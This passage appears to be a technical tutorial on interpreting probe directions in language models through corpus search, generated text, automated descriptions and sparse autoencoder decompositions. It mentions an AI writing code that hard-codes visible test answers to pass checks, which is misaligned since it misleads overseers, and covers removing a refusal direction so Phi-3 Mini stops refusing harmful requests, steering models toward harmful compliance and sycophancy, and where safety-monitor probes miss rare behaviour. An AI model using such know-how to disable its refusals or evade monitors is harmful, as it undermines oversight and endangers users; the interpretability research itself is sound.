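In another experiment, which is closer to the case of a probe's weights, they trained small additions to the model. Each addition takes the dot product of the hidden state with one direction and makes the model produce a set phrase when it detects a trigger. When the triggers were words such as "Norway" or "violin", 49% of the passages retrieved for the direction named the trigger, compared with 5% when the triggers were three-digit codes. These figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better, which is another reason to read both ends of a probe's ranking.

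Part of the problem is that a corpus may not contain a good match. For directions taken from held-out text, doubling the corpus raised the best cosine similarity by only about 0.025. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Qwen to write matching text. It receives a direction v and generates a text x, and its training reward is the highest cosine similarity between v and the hidden states hₜ that the original model computes for x:

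s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

A single generated text reached an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best passage in the corpus. If similarity rises by 0.025 each time the corpus doubles in size, a corpus search would need about 2.5 billion tokens to reach 0.80. With eight generated texts per concept vector, the judge identified 95.8% of the concepts.

Corpus passages were better than generated texts for describing the full range of inputs that activate a sparse autoencoder feature. Descriptions based on corpus passages covered 71% of new activating passages, compared with 38% for those based on generated texts. The generated texts were less varied, so the descriptions based on them were too narrow. For a probe, it makes sense to use generated text to identify the concept and corpus text to find its limits. However, the generator is specific to one model, and De Schamphelaere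 and colleagues don't report results for the weights of logistic-regression probes.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Someone with one probe can read a few hundred examples by hand. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many to interpret this way, so researchers have automated the work. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) collects activations over a broad dataset and has a language model describe what the activating texts have in common. It then tests how well a model can use the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The same pipeline can describe a probe. The model writing the description should not see the probe's label, because it could simply repeat the label.

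The version in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suits probes particularly well because it uses the whole range of scores. It sorts documents into bins by their highest activation, cuts a snippet around the strongest token in each, and prompts for a description of at most 20 words. A model then uses the description to guess which bin other documents came from, and the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins measures the description's quality.

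Templeton and colleagues had a model grade examples from 0 to 3 by how well they fit a description. An example gets a 3 if the description cleanly matches the highlighted text, and a 1 if the description matches the context but not the text near the highlight. Many of Hollowell's peaks might have received a 1, which would have separated them from passages unrelated to the emotion.

A description can score well on such tests and still be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although it also covers many phrases that don't activate the feature. Random text rarely contains the word, so random negative examples hardly test whether the description is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder negatives, which are texts that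 activate a similar feature but not the one in question. For a probe, the harder negatives could be low-scoring texts that seem to fit the description.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that two kinds of test catch opposite errors. If a model writes new texts from the description, an overly broad description will produce many that don't activate the feature. If a model instead checks the description against known activating texts, an overly narrow one will miss some of them. The two tests can give very different results. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on a standard test, but none of the new texts written to match activated them. In three cases, this may be because the new texts began with the relevant words.

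In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features from two models and found that the choice of examples also affects these scores. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how consistent each feature's score remained, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values below 0.5 are poor. The table shows the results for the most stable test, in which a model uses the description to sort activating texts from random ones.

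| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model writing the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Which examples were sampled mattered much more than which model wrote the description. Some of the variation between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for code will look different on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

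The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so getting the same description twice is not evidence that it is accurate. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several independent draws and reporting the corpus, the number of examples and how they were selected. For a single probe, this takes little more compute than running the pipeline once, because the hidden states can be computed once and reused.

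## Breaking the vector into sparse autoencoder features

Top-scoring examples are hard to read when a direction combines several concepts. A sparse autoencoder can help to separate them. Its features have their own top examples, and often written descriptions too. If we can express a probe direction as a sum of a few features, we can look up what each part responds to. We want coefficients aᵢ, most of them zero, such that

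v ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, scaled to length 1.

A decoder direction is a kind of activation pattern, so v should be the probe's pattern or difference of means rather than its weights. Encoder directions are less suitable. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they act as gates and must be nearly perpendicular to typical hidden states to keep their features inactive on most tokens. Their geometry therefore partly reflects this constraint rather than meaning.

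We can get the coefficients by comparing v with each decoder direction, passing v through the encoder, or searching for a small set of features that together reconstruct v. These methods can give very different coefficients.

### Comparing the direction with each feature

The simplest method ranks the features by their cosine similarity with v, which takes a single matrix multiplication. As with token lists, the highest similarity needs to be compared with a baseline. Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so in an autoencoder with 16,384 features, even a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with the most similar feature.

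Cosine matching considers each feature separately, which can mislead in two ways. If v is an equal sum of 25 perpendicular features, its cosine with each is only 0.2, although together they explain it completely. Overlapping features, by contrast, all score highly by matching the same part of v, so near-duplicates can fill the list of top matches. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* mentions several features in GPT-2 XL that represent nearly the same thing, including two for the word "wedding".

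A high cosine also shows only that two vectors point in similar directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features with similar decoder directions may be active on different tokens, and that two features with low cosines can jointly produce a third.

Some researchers compare the decoder directions with the probe's weights w instead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) justifies this by replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which gives, apart from a constant,

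w·x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x)·(w·dᵢ)

The probe's score therefore rises by w·dᵢ when feature i becomes one unit more active. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the weights are (1, −1), the signal moves the hidden state along (1, 0), and the noise moves it along (1, 1). If the autoencoder has a feature for each, w·dᵢ is correctly 1 for the signal and 0 for the noise. The pattern (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the signal feature but also 0.71 with the noise feature, because the two features overlap.

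This calculation shows which features the probe is sensitive to, but not that w is a sum of those features. A feature with a large w·dᵢ may also never be active in the texts we care about.

### Passing the direction through the encoder

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns a vector v into feature activities fᵢ(v) = ReLU(eᵢ·v + cᵢ). *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why applying the encoder to the probe direction is a mistake.

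They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, one with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer. For each pair, they took the difference between the two layer 14 hidden states at the answer letter, and then averaged the differences across pairs. They passed this vector through a public sparse autoencoder and did the same with a vector of zeros. The table shows every feature that was among the five most active for either vector.

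| Feature | Activity for the corrigibility vector | Activity for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |

The zero vector contains no information, so its activities come entirely from the encoder's constants cᵢ. The corrigibility vector shares four of its top five features with the zero vector, with nearly the same activities. It adds only about 6 to the activity of feature 4888 and 0.4 to that of feature 15603. Someone who looked up these features to interpret the corrigibility vector would mostly be interpreting the constants.

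This happens partly because the corrigibility vector is much shorter than a normal hidden state, which makes eᵢ·v small compared with cᵢ. Mayne and colleagues found that making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Hidden states contain components that are present whatever the prompt, and the encoder's constants compensate for them.

Suppose eᵢ·x is about −90 for every ordinary hidden state x, and cᵢ is +90. The feature is then inactive on ordinary text. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes the shared component, so eᵢ·v is near zero and the encoder returns about 90. Multiplying v by 20 leaves eᵢ·v near zero, so the encoder still returns about 90.

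Leaving out the constants would not be enough either, because they also keep most features inactive. Without them, about half of all features would have positive activity for a typical direction.

### Features with negative coefficients

An encoder also can't return negative numbers, but the difference between two classes should be negative for features that are more active in the negative class. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt were more active on the negative prompts. The encoder assigns these features an activity of zero, so they look irrelevant to the vector.

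It can even return an unrelated feature in their place. Suppose an autoencoder has two features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), the same encoder directions, and no constants. Let v = −d₁ = (−1, 0), so feature 1 is less active in the positive class and feature 2 does not contribute.

| Method | Result | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.8·d₂ | 0.6 |
| Best fit with non-negative coefficients | 0.8·d₂ | 0.6 |
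| Best fit with signed coefficients | −1·d₁ | 0 |

The encoder computes ReLU(−1) = 0 for feature 1 and ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 for feature 2. The reconstruction 0.8·d₂ is (−0.64, 0.48), which leaves an error of (−0.36, −0.48), of length 0.6. Adding any positive amount of d₁ would increase the error, so no algorithm restricted to non-negative coefficients can do better. If feature 1 responds to legal language and feature 2 to sports commentary, v means "less legal language", but we would conclude from the encoder's output that it represents sports commentary. Cosine matching gives −1 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2, so sorting by absolute value correctly puts feature 1 first.

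Mayne and colleagues found a real case with almost the same geometry. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector should have a negative coefficient for it, but the encoder returned 0.00. The encoder did activate feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004.

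The negative features can matter for a vector's effect as well as its interpretation. Google DeepMind studied a steering vector for GPT-2 XL, the difference between the hidden states for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". A version made only from the ten most active features of the positive prompt steered poorly. Subtracting three to five features that were active only on the negative prompt made it steer much better, although the researchers weren't sure why.

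Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the hidden states of the two classes separately and subtracting one set of feature activations from the other. This method, covered in the next section, requires the original examples. If only the direction is available, the remaining option is sparse approximation.

### Sparse approximation step by step

Sparse approximation ignores the encoder and uses only the decoder directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes an encoder as a one-pass approximation to an optimisation problem, which is to find coefficients that rebuild the input accurately while staying sparse. Solving that problem directly for v avoids the encoder's constants. An exact solution is impractical for thousands of features, so researchers choose features greedily. The basic algorithm is matching pursuit:

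1. Start with the residual r equal to v.
2. Compute dᵢ·r for every feature and choose the one with the largest absolute value.
3. Use that dot product as the feature's coefficient aᵢ, and subtract aᵢdᵢ from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of features is reached.

The algorithm first picks the same feature as cosine matching. It then scores features only on the part of v that is still unexplained, so near-duplicates of a chosen feature rank lower.

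For example, take d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The dot products with v are 2.6 and 2.2, so matching pursuit chooses d₁ with a coefficient of 2.6. This leaves r = (0, 0.8), and the next choice is d₂ with a coefficient of 0.64. The algorithm has found the right features, but the coefficients should be 2 and 1. The coefficient for d₁ is too large because it includes the part of d₂ that overlaps with d₁, and matching pursuit doesn't correct it later.

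Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by recalculating all the coefficients with least squares whenever it adds a feature, which gives exactly 2 and 1 here. Gradient pursuit, which Gurnee and colleagues used to approximate probes with lens vectors, replaces the least-squares calculation with a cheaper update that runs well on graphics processors. After choosing a feature, it computes

gᵢ = dᵢ·r for the chosen features, and 0 for all others

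c = Σ gᵢdᵢ

aᵢ → aᵢ + gᵢ·(c·r)/(c·c)

The vector g is the direction in which changing the coefficients reduces the error fastest, and the fraction is the step size that reduces it most. In the example, further updates move the coefficients from 2.6 and 0.64 towards 2 and 1.

Google DeepMind's published pseudocode for gradient pursuit was written for hidden states, so it keeps the coefficients non-negative. It selects the feature with the largest positive dot product and sets any negative coefficient to zero after each update. For a probe direction, the code should instead select by absolute value and keep negative coefficients. Otherwise, the result for v = −d₁ will again be 0.8·d₂.

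Small coefficients are not very reliable. Google DeepMind compared gradient pursuit with an autoencoder's own encoder on hidden states, and the two methods agreed closely on the activations of strongly active features but hardly at all on those of weakly active ones.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used a different algorithm, which allows negative coefficients. It gives every feature a coefficient and a mask that can switch the feature off, and trains both to increase the approximation's cosine similarity with v while keeping as few features as possible. They applied it to differences of means between pairs of image classes in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that processes images and text. Fewer than 100 of about 32,000 features approximated these vectors well, while random vectors needed more. With only 20 features, the approximations steered the model about as well as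 the originals. The signs were meaningful, since features with positive coefficients were active on images of the positive class and those with negative coefficients on images of the negative class.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer autoencoder design that could make the encoder more usable. The encoder scores every decoder direction against the same transformed input, which amounts to the first step of non-negative matching pursuit. The features' offsets all come from one shared vector instead of separately learned constants, so in principle we could leave that vector out when encoding a difference. Overlapping features and negative coefficients would still be a problem, because the encoder doesn't update the residual between choices.

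### Rebuilding a refusal direction from two features

The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tests sparse approximation on a direction with a known effect. Removing this direction from the hidden states of Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers recovered the direction by comparing the model's weights with those of a public version from which someone had already removed it. They used gradient pursuit to approximate the direction with two features from an autoencoder at layer 16.

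Judging by their top-activating examples, both features were related to refusal, and one was more active on apologies. The researchers removed either the original direction or its reconstruction from the model, then measured how often the model refused and how safe its answers were. Removing the reconstruction suppressed refusals better than removing the original, and almost as well as a direction optimised for that purpose. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't get worse.

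This is good evidence that the two features capture the part of the direction that controls refusal. It doesn't mean they capture the whole direction, because an exact copy would have performed the same as the original, not better. The original may have contained other components that made it less effective. The researchers also warn that the result may not be robust. They used 100 samples and a single model to judge safety, performance got worse with more or fewer features, and the original may not have been the best refusal direction to start from.

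Two other methods picked the same two features, which is reassuring. One was FISTA, an algorithm that finds sparse coefficients by penalising their total size. The other took the difference between the average feature activities for harmless and harmful prompts. However, all three methods used the same autoencoder, so a different autoencoder might have given a different answer.

Decomposing a sycophancy direction worked less well. The researchers built the direction from multiple-choice answers and approximated it with three features. One was active on answers, including wrong ones, another on repeated phrases, and the third on multiple-choice text after the answer. With the original direction added, Phi-3 Mini generated a response agreeing that everyone should eat candy for every meal. The response with the reconstruction started with agreement, followed by a statement that this was not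 a good idea. The researchers found no sparse combination of features that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering in Gemma 1 or Gemma 2.

The three features are still informative, because at least one of them is about the format of the training data rather than sycophancy. Finding such a feature in a probe direction is a good reason to test the probe on data in another format.

### Many decompositions fit almost equally well

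A sparse autoencoder has far more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so a direction has no single correct decomposition. In 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 linearly independent features can rebuild any vector exactly if the coefficients can be negative. A perfect reconstruction from thousands of features is therefore uninformative, and a decomposition is useful only if it uses few features.

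A vector can also have more than one short decomposition. Suppose a feature for fear has the direction (1, 0), one for physical symptoms has (0, 1), and one for panic attacks has (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) then equals one unit of the panic feature, and also 0.6 of the fear feature plus 0.8 of the physical symptoms feature. A sparse algorithm returns the panic feature because that decomposition has only one term. If the autoencoder had not learned that feature, the algorithm would return the other two.

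As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, sparse combinations remain distinguishable when the directions are nearly perpendicular. By a standard result in sparse approximation, if no two features have a cosine similarity above m in absolute value, an exact decomposition into fewer than ½(1 + 1/m) features is the unique shortest one. For m = 0.1, this covers decompositions into up to five features. The autoencoder that Mayne and colleagues used has at least one pair with a cosine of −0.82, which lowers the limit to 1.1, so the guarantee covers only a single feature. This is a worst case, and decompositions that avoid such pairs may well be stable, but we can't assume that they are.

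We can test a decomposition by deleting its largest feature from the dictionary and running the algorithm again. If the new features fit almost as well, the original feature was only one of several possible explanations. If the new features have similar descriptions, we can still trust the general theme.

Steering a model often can't show which of several competing decompositions is right. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different vectors, including ones altered by perpendicular perturbations, had equivalent effects on behaviour. So a reconstruction that has the same steering effect as the original vector may still point in a different direction and have a different decomposition.

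### Dependence on the autoencoder

The choice of autoencoder can matter even more than the choice of algorithm. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 32,768 features each, one using web text from the Pile and the other using a million chatbot conversations. They then used features from each autoencoder to approximate a refusal direction, the difference of means between 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions.

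It took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to fit the direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder. The table shows the three features whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless instructions.

| Autoencoder | Difference | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | The end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
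| Chat | −0.79 | The end of a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 1.18 | Formatting tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | The end of a harmless instruction |

Someone with only the web-text autoencoder could have concluded that the direction represents formatting and chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an autoencoder to learn a feature for them. General measures of quality would not have revealed the problem, because the two autoencoders explained similar shares of the variance on chat data (81% and 75%). The result comes from one small model and a single autoencoder for each dataset, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or autoencoders.

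An autoencoder whose training data resembles the probe's is therefore a better choice. In this experiment, the training data mattered more than the exact version of the model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

Even the random seed used in training affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features.

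The effect can be large for trained classifiers as well. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained a linear probe on vectors from CLIP to detect blonde hair in photographs. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in the same space. They took the dot product of the probe's weights with each decoder direction and named each feature after the word or phrase closest to it. With a standard autoencoder, the leading features included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With an autoencoder trained to use the same features for images and text, they included "blonde woman" and "blond girl", which correctly suggested that the probe also relied on gender.

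Kaushik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the naming step, which fails for features that respond only to images. The features in the first list may have been relevant but badly named. When we decompose a vector into features, we should therefore look at their top-activating examples as well as their labels.

If no suitable autoencoder exists for a model, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* offers an alternative that takes about 1% of the time needed to train one. It builds a dictionary from hidden states, adding a state whenever matching pursuit can't accurately reconstruct it from the existing entries. The method has been applied to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Each entry is a hidden state from a real text, so we could interpret the entry by reading that text.

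### Training an autoencoder on differences

The most direct solution to Mayne and colleagues' problem is to train the autoencoder on differences between hidden states. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each token's hidden state in the positive texts with the most similar hidden state from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. They then trained an autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. A behaviour that is weaker in the positive class can have its own feature in this autoencoder, so non-negative coefficients are less of a restriction.

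They tried this on two 7–8 billion parameter models with two datasets, one contrasting medical text with general instructions and the other contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. They rescaled the difference of means to the average length of the training differences and passed it through the encoder. The reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and 9 to 14 of the 16 features were active. Rescaling works here because the autoencoder's training data lacked the shared components that subtraction removes. The high similarity is not strong evidence that the features are meaningful, since the vector is close to an average of the data the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct.

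The steering results are more convincing. The unsafe direction contained features for calling a request illegal or declining to give details, presumably because some of the answers labelled unsafe included such language. Adding the whole direction to Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13 raised its score for complying with harmful requests from 0.018 to only 0.057. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of the refusal features before adding the direction, the score rose to 0.352. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.014 to 0.084 at layer 15. Removing the refusal feature made little difference at a later layer of each model. Interpreting the vector simply as "unsafe" would miss the refusal component, which works against the vector's expected effect.

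Hiramatsu and colleagues don't consider their decomposition unique. A different random seed gave similar themes, but the number of features and their exact meanings changed. A larger autoencoder gave a more detailed decomposition. In one setting, 7 features from a 16-feature autoencoder passed their tests for relevance and consistency, compared with 33 from a 128-feature one. A single "hacking" feature in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for malware, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks in a larger one.

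The method needs thousands of labelled examples, so someone who has only the probe direction can't use it. Its features also have no existing descriptions, so Hiramatsu and colleagues had to steer with each one and have a language model describe how the answers changed.

### The part the features leave out

Every sparse approximation of the vector v leaves a residual r, and the unexplained share of v's squared norm is ‖r‖²/‖v‖². For a least-squares fit, this share equals 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between v and its reconstruction. A cosine of 0.96 leaves about 8% unexplained, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves 51%.

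The explained share increases with every feature we add, even for a meaningless vector. With 16,384 features and 2,304 dimensions, 20 well-chosen features would explain roughly 10% of a random direction. We should therefore compare the probe's share with the shares for random directions and for probes trained on shuffled labels, using the same number of features. A curve showing the share for 1, 5, 20 and 100 features is more useful than any single number. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, a few features account for most of what the autoencoder can explain. If it rises slowly, as it does for a random direction, the features probably don't describe the probe well.

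A large residual has several possible causes. The autoencoder may have no feature for the concept, as can happen with refusal if it was trained on web text, or the concept may be spread over many features. The direction may also contain noise from a small training set, which no autoencoder should be able to explain. Comparing the residuals of probes trained on different halves of the data can help identify noise. If the residuals point in similar directions, they contain something systematic that the features do not capture.

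We can also score held-out examples with the reconstruction and the residual separately. If the residual distinguishes the two classes about as well as the full direction does, the listed features leave out something that matters for detection, even if their descriptions make sense.

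## Explaining the probe's score with active features

Decomposing a probe direction treats all features alike, including those that are never active on the texts we care about. When a monitor flags a text, we want to know which features raised its score. We can find out by decomposing the text's hidden state instead of the direction.

### The score as a sum

Recall that a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into active features, a constant vector b_dec and an error e:

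x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec + e

Taking the dot product of both sides with the probe's weights w gives

w·x = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + w·e

Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe's weights. The equation is exact for any autoencoder because e is the remainder after the other terms. If the terms don't add up to the probe's score, there is a mistake in the code. One easy mistake is forgetting to reverse the rescaling that some autoencoders apply to hidden states before encoding them.

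Suppose an autoencoder has three features:

| Term | Activation | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bias, w·b_dec | | | 0.1 |
| Error, w·e | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

Feature 3 aligns best with the probe but contributes nothing, because it isn't active on this text. The error contributes 0.7 of the 2.9, or 24%.

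The encoder is more reliable on x than on a bare probe direction, because it was trained on vectors like x. A feature's contribution can be negative, because its alignment can be negative even though its activation can't. If the probe scores the average hidden state of a reply, we should encode each token separately and average the activations.

A score of zero has no special meaning, so it often helps to compare the text with a reference, such as the average over many ordinary texts. If the average activations in the example are (3, 0, 0) and the average error term is 0.6, the average score is 1.3, and our text exceeds it by 1.6. Feature 2 accounts for 1.5 of that difference and the error for 0.1, while feature 1 contributes nothing because it is equally active on ordinary text. The error's share falls from 24% of the score to 6% of the difference, so any percentage should be reported with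 its reference.

Percentages are also misleading when large contributions cancel. Listing the signed values together with the error is safer. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which splits token logits into features in a similar way, always shows the unexplained remainder next to the contributions.

### Alignment alone picks different features

*Decodability is Not Causality* measures how much including the activations changes which features are selected. The study compared two lists of 16 features for a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, with the model told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. The first list contained the features, out of 16,384, with the largest alignments w·dᵢ in absolute value. For the second, the researchers trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature to reproduce the probe's score from the contributions fᵢ(w·dᵢ), with a penalty that favoured using few features,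 and took the 16 features with the highest weights. Only three features appeared in both lists.

They then removed each set of features from the hidden states.

| Features removed | Relative change in the probe's score | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen using activations | 0.40 | 17.6% |
| 16 with the largest alignments | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.002 | 0.8% |

The list that took activations into account explained the score better, and its features had more influence on the model's answers. Removing these 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. The result comes from one layer of one model, but there is little reason to use alignments alone when texts are available.

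How the probe was trained also affects which features appear. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same data had training accuracies of at least 98% whatever the penalty on large weights. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe, only about 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. A feature list therefore explains one weight vector, and another equally accurate truth probe may need a different list.

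### What the error term may contain

The error term can make up most of the score. *Decodability is Not Causality* also examined a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The probe's score was 3.84, of which 1.00 (26%) came from the reconstruction, the part that the features account for, and 2.84 (74%) came from the error. Removing 50 features chosen to explain the score flipped 32.7% of the probe's decisions when the probe was applied to reconstructions, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the real hidden states.

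In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) investigated what such errors consist of by testing how well a linear map could predict each error vector from the hidden state. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, linear maps predicted about half of the error on average, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

The predictable part gets smaller as autoencoders get larger, which suggests that it contains features the smaller ones hadn't learned. The unpredictable part stays roughly constant in the middle layers if the number of active features per token is fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable features. They conclude that this part probably isn't a sum of missing features, so a larger autoencoder may never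 explain it. Both parts still affected the model's next-token predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

We can use this distinction to investigate a probe's error term. If e is approximately Bx for some matrix B, then

w·e ≈ w·(Bx) = (Bᵀw)·x

The predictable part of the error term is therefore the score of another linear probe, with weights Bᵀw. We can find these weights with an ordinary regression that predicts w·e from x, then look at the texts that score highest on them. More simply, we can rank texts by w·e itself. If the top texts have something in common, the autoencoder is probably missing a feature for it. We can also repeat the decomposition with a larger autoencoder and see whether new features account for part of what was in the error term.

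Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from an autoencoder's features, which matters because many safety probes are meant to detect behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features, some much more frequent than others. The best type recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real hidden states, but the result fits the earlier finding that an autoencoder trained on web text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests.

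The error also tends to be larger on unusual inputs, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). The texts a monitor flags may well be unusual, so we should measure the error's contribution on those texts rather than rely on an average over web text, which could be much too low.

### Subtracting average activations between the classes

To explain why a probe separates two classes, rather than why it gave one text a high score, we can compare average feature activations. Let Δᵢ be the average activation of feature i on positive examples minus its average on negative ones. Averaging the autoencoder's equation over each class and subtracting gives

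μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Σ Δᵢdᵢ + (average error⁺ − average error⁻)

Mayne and colleagues recommend this method. The constant vector cancels, and the coefficients can be negative. We need to encode the examples before averaging them, because the encoder isn't linear.

The differences Δᵢ show how the classes differ, but the probe may not use all of those differences. Feature i contributes Δᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the average gap between the two classes' scores. Suppose a punctuation feature has Δ = 5 and an alignment w·d of 0.01, while a feature for false claims has Δ = 0.5 and an alignment of 2. The punctuation feature adds only 0.05 to the gap, while the false-claims feature adds 1. If we sorted by Δ, we would wrongly conclude that the probe depends mainly on punctuation.

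Researchers often use Δ to choose features for a new probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes the usual procedure of taking the k features with the largest absolute differences and training a linear classifier on their activations. Sorting by the raw difference favours features with generally large activations. The paper mentions an earlier finding that normalising the differences improves accuracy when k is below 32 but is unnecessary for larger k. Explanations usually use a small k, so normalising makes sense for them.

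### Training a probe on feature activations

We can also select features by training a new probe on them. Its score is Σ βᵢfᵢ(x), and a penalty on the total size of the coefficients βᵢ sets most of them to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on features are not consistently more accurate than ordinary ones, so the main reason to train one here is that each coefficient corresponds to a feature with a readable description.

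A small example from an online forum used 64 pairs of training sentences. One sentence in each pair was about AI or computers, such as "Neural networks learn patterns from data", and the other was about people or traditional processes, such as "Students learn patterns from textbooks". The probe kept 82 of about 16,000 features from layer 16 of a small Gemma model. It correctly classified 100% of the training sentences and 88.5% of the held-out sentences.

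The feature with the largest coefficient responded to innovation and technology development, and the next two to software and servers. A feature for artificial intelligence ranked twelfth. The probe had therefore learned something closer to "technology" than "AI", which makes sense because the sentences covered computers in general. A feature described as responding to fortune cookies and superstitions had a negative coefficient. This could reflect a bad description, an accident of the small dataset, or a real pattern in the sentences. We would have to look at the feature's top-activating examples to find out.

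We can easily edit such a probe by deleting a suspicious feature or reversing the sign of its coefficient. We can then build a steering vector, Σ βᵢdᵢ, by adding up the features' decoder directions dᵢ, weighted by their coefficients βᵢ. With this example's vector strongly subtracted, the model described itself as "a woman of the sea". It still said it was an AI when asked directly, so the vector hadn't removed the concept.

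Like alignments, the coefficients don't reflect how active a feature is, so we should multiply them by typical activations before ranking the features. If two features are near duplicates, the penalty may set one's coefficient to zero more or less arbitrarily, so a zero coefficient doesn't mean that a feature is unrelated to the concept. With thousands of features and only about a hundred sentences, many different sets of features could separate the training classes perfectly. Repeating the training on random subsets of the data would show which features are selected consistently.

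Training a new probe on the same labels shows how features could distinguish the classes, but the original probe may distinguish them differently. To explain the original probe, we should train the feature coefficients to predict its scores instead of the labels. We should then report how much of the variation in those scores the selected features predict on new texts.

### Denoised concept vectors

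Instead of replacing the original vector, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use features to clean it up. They rank features by

sᵢ = |Δᵢ| / (σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻²)

where the denominator adds the variances of the feature's activation in the two classes. This favours features that differ consistently between the classes. It also favours features with small activations, since making a feature's activations ten times larger multiplies Δ by 10 but the variances by 100. Dividing by a standard deviation would avoid this.

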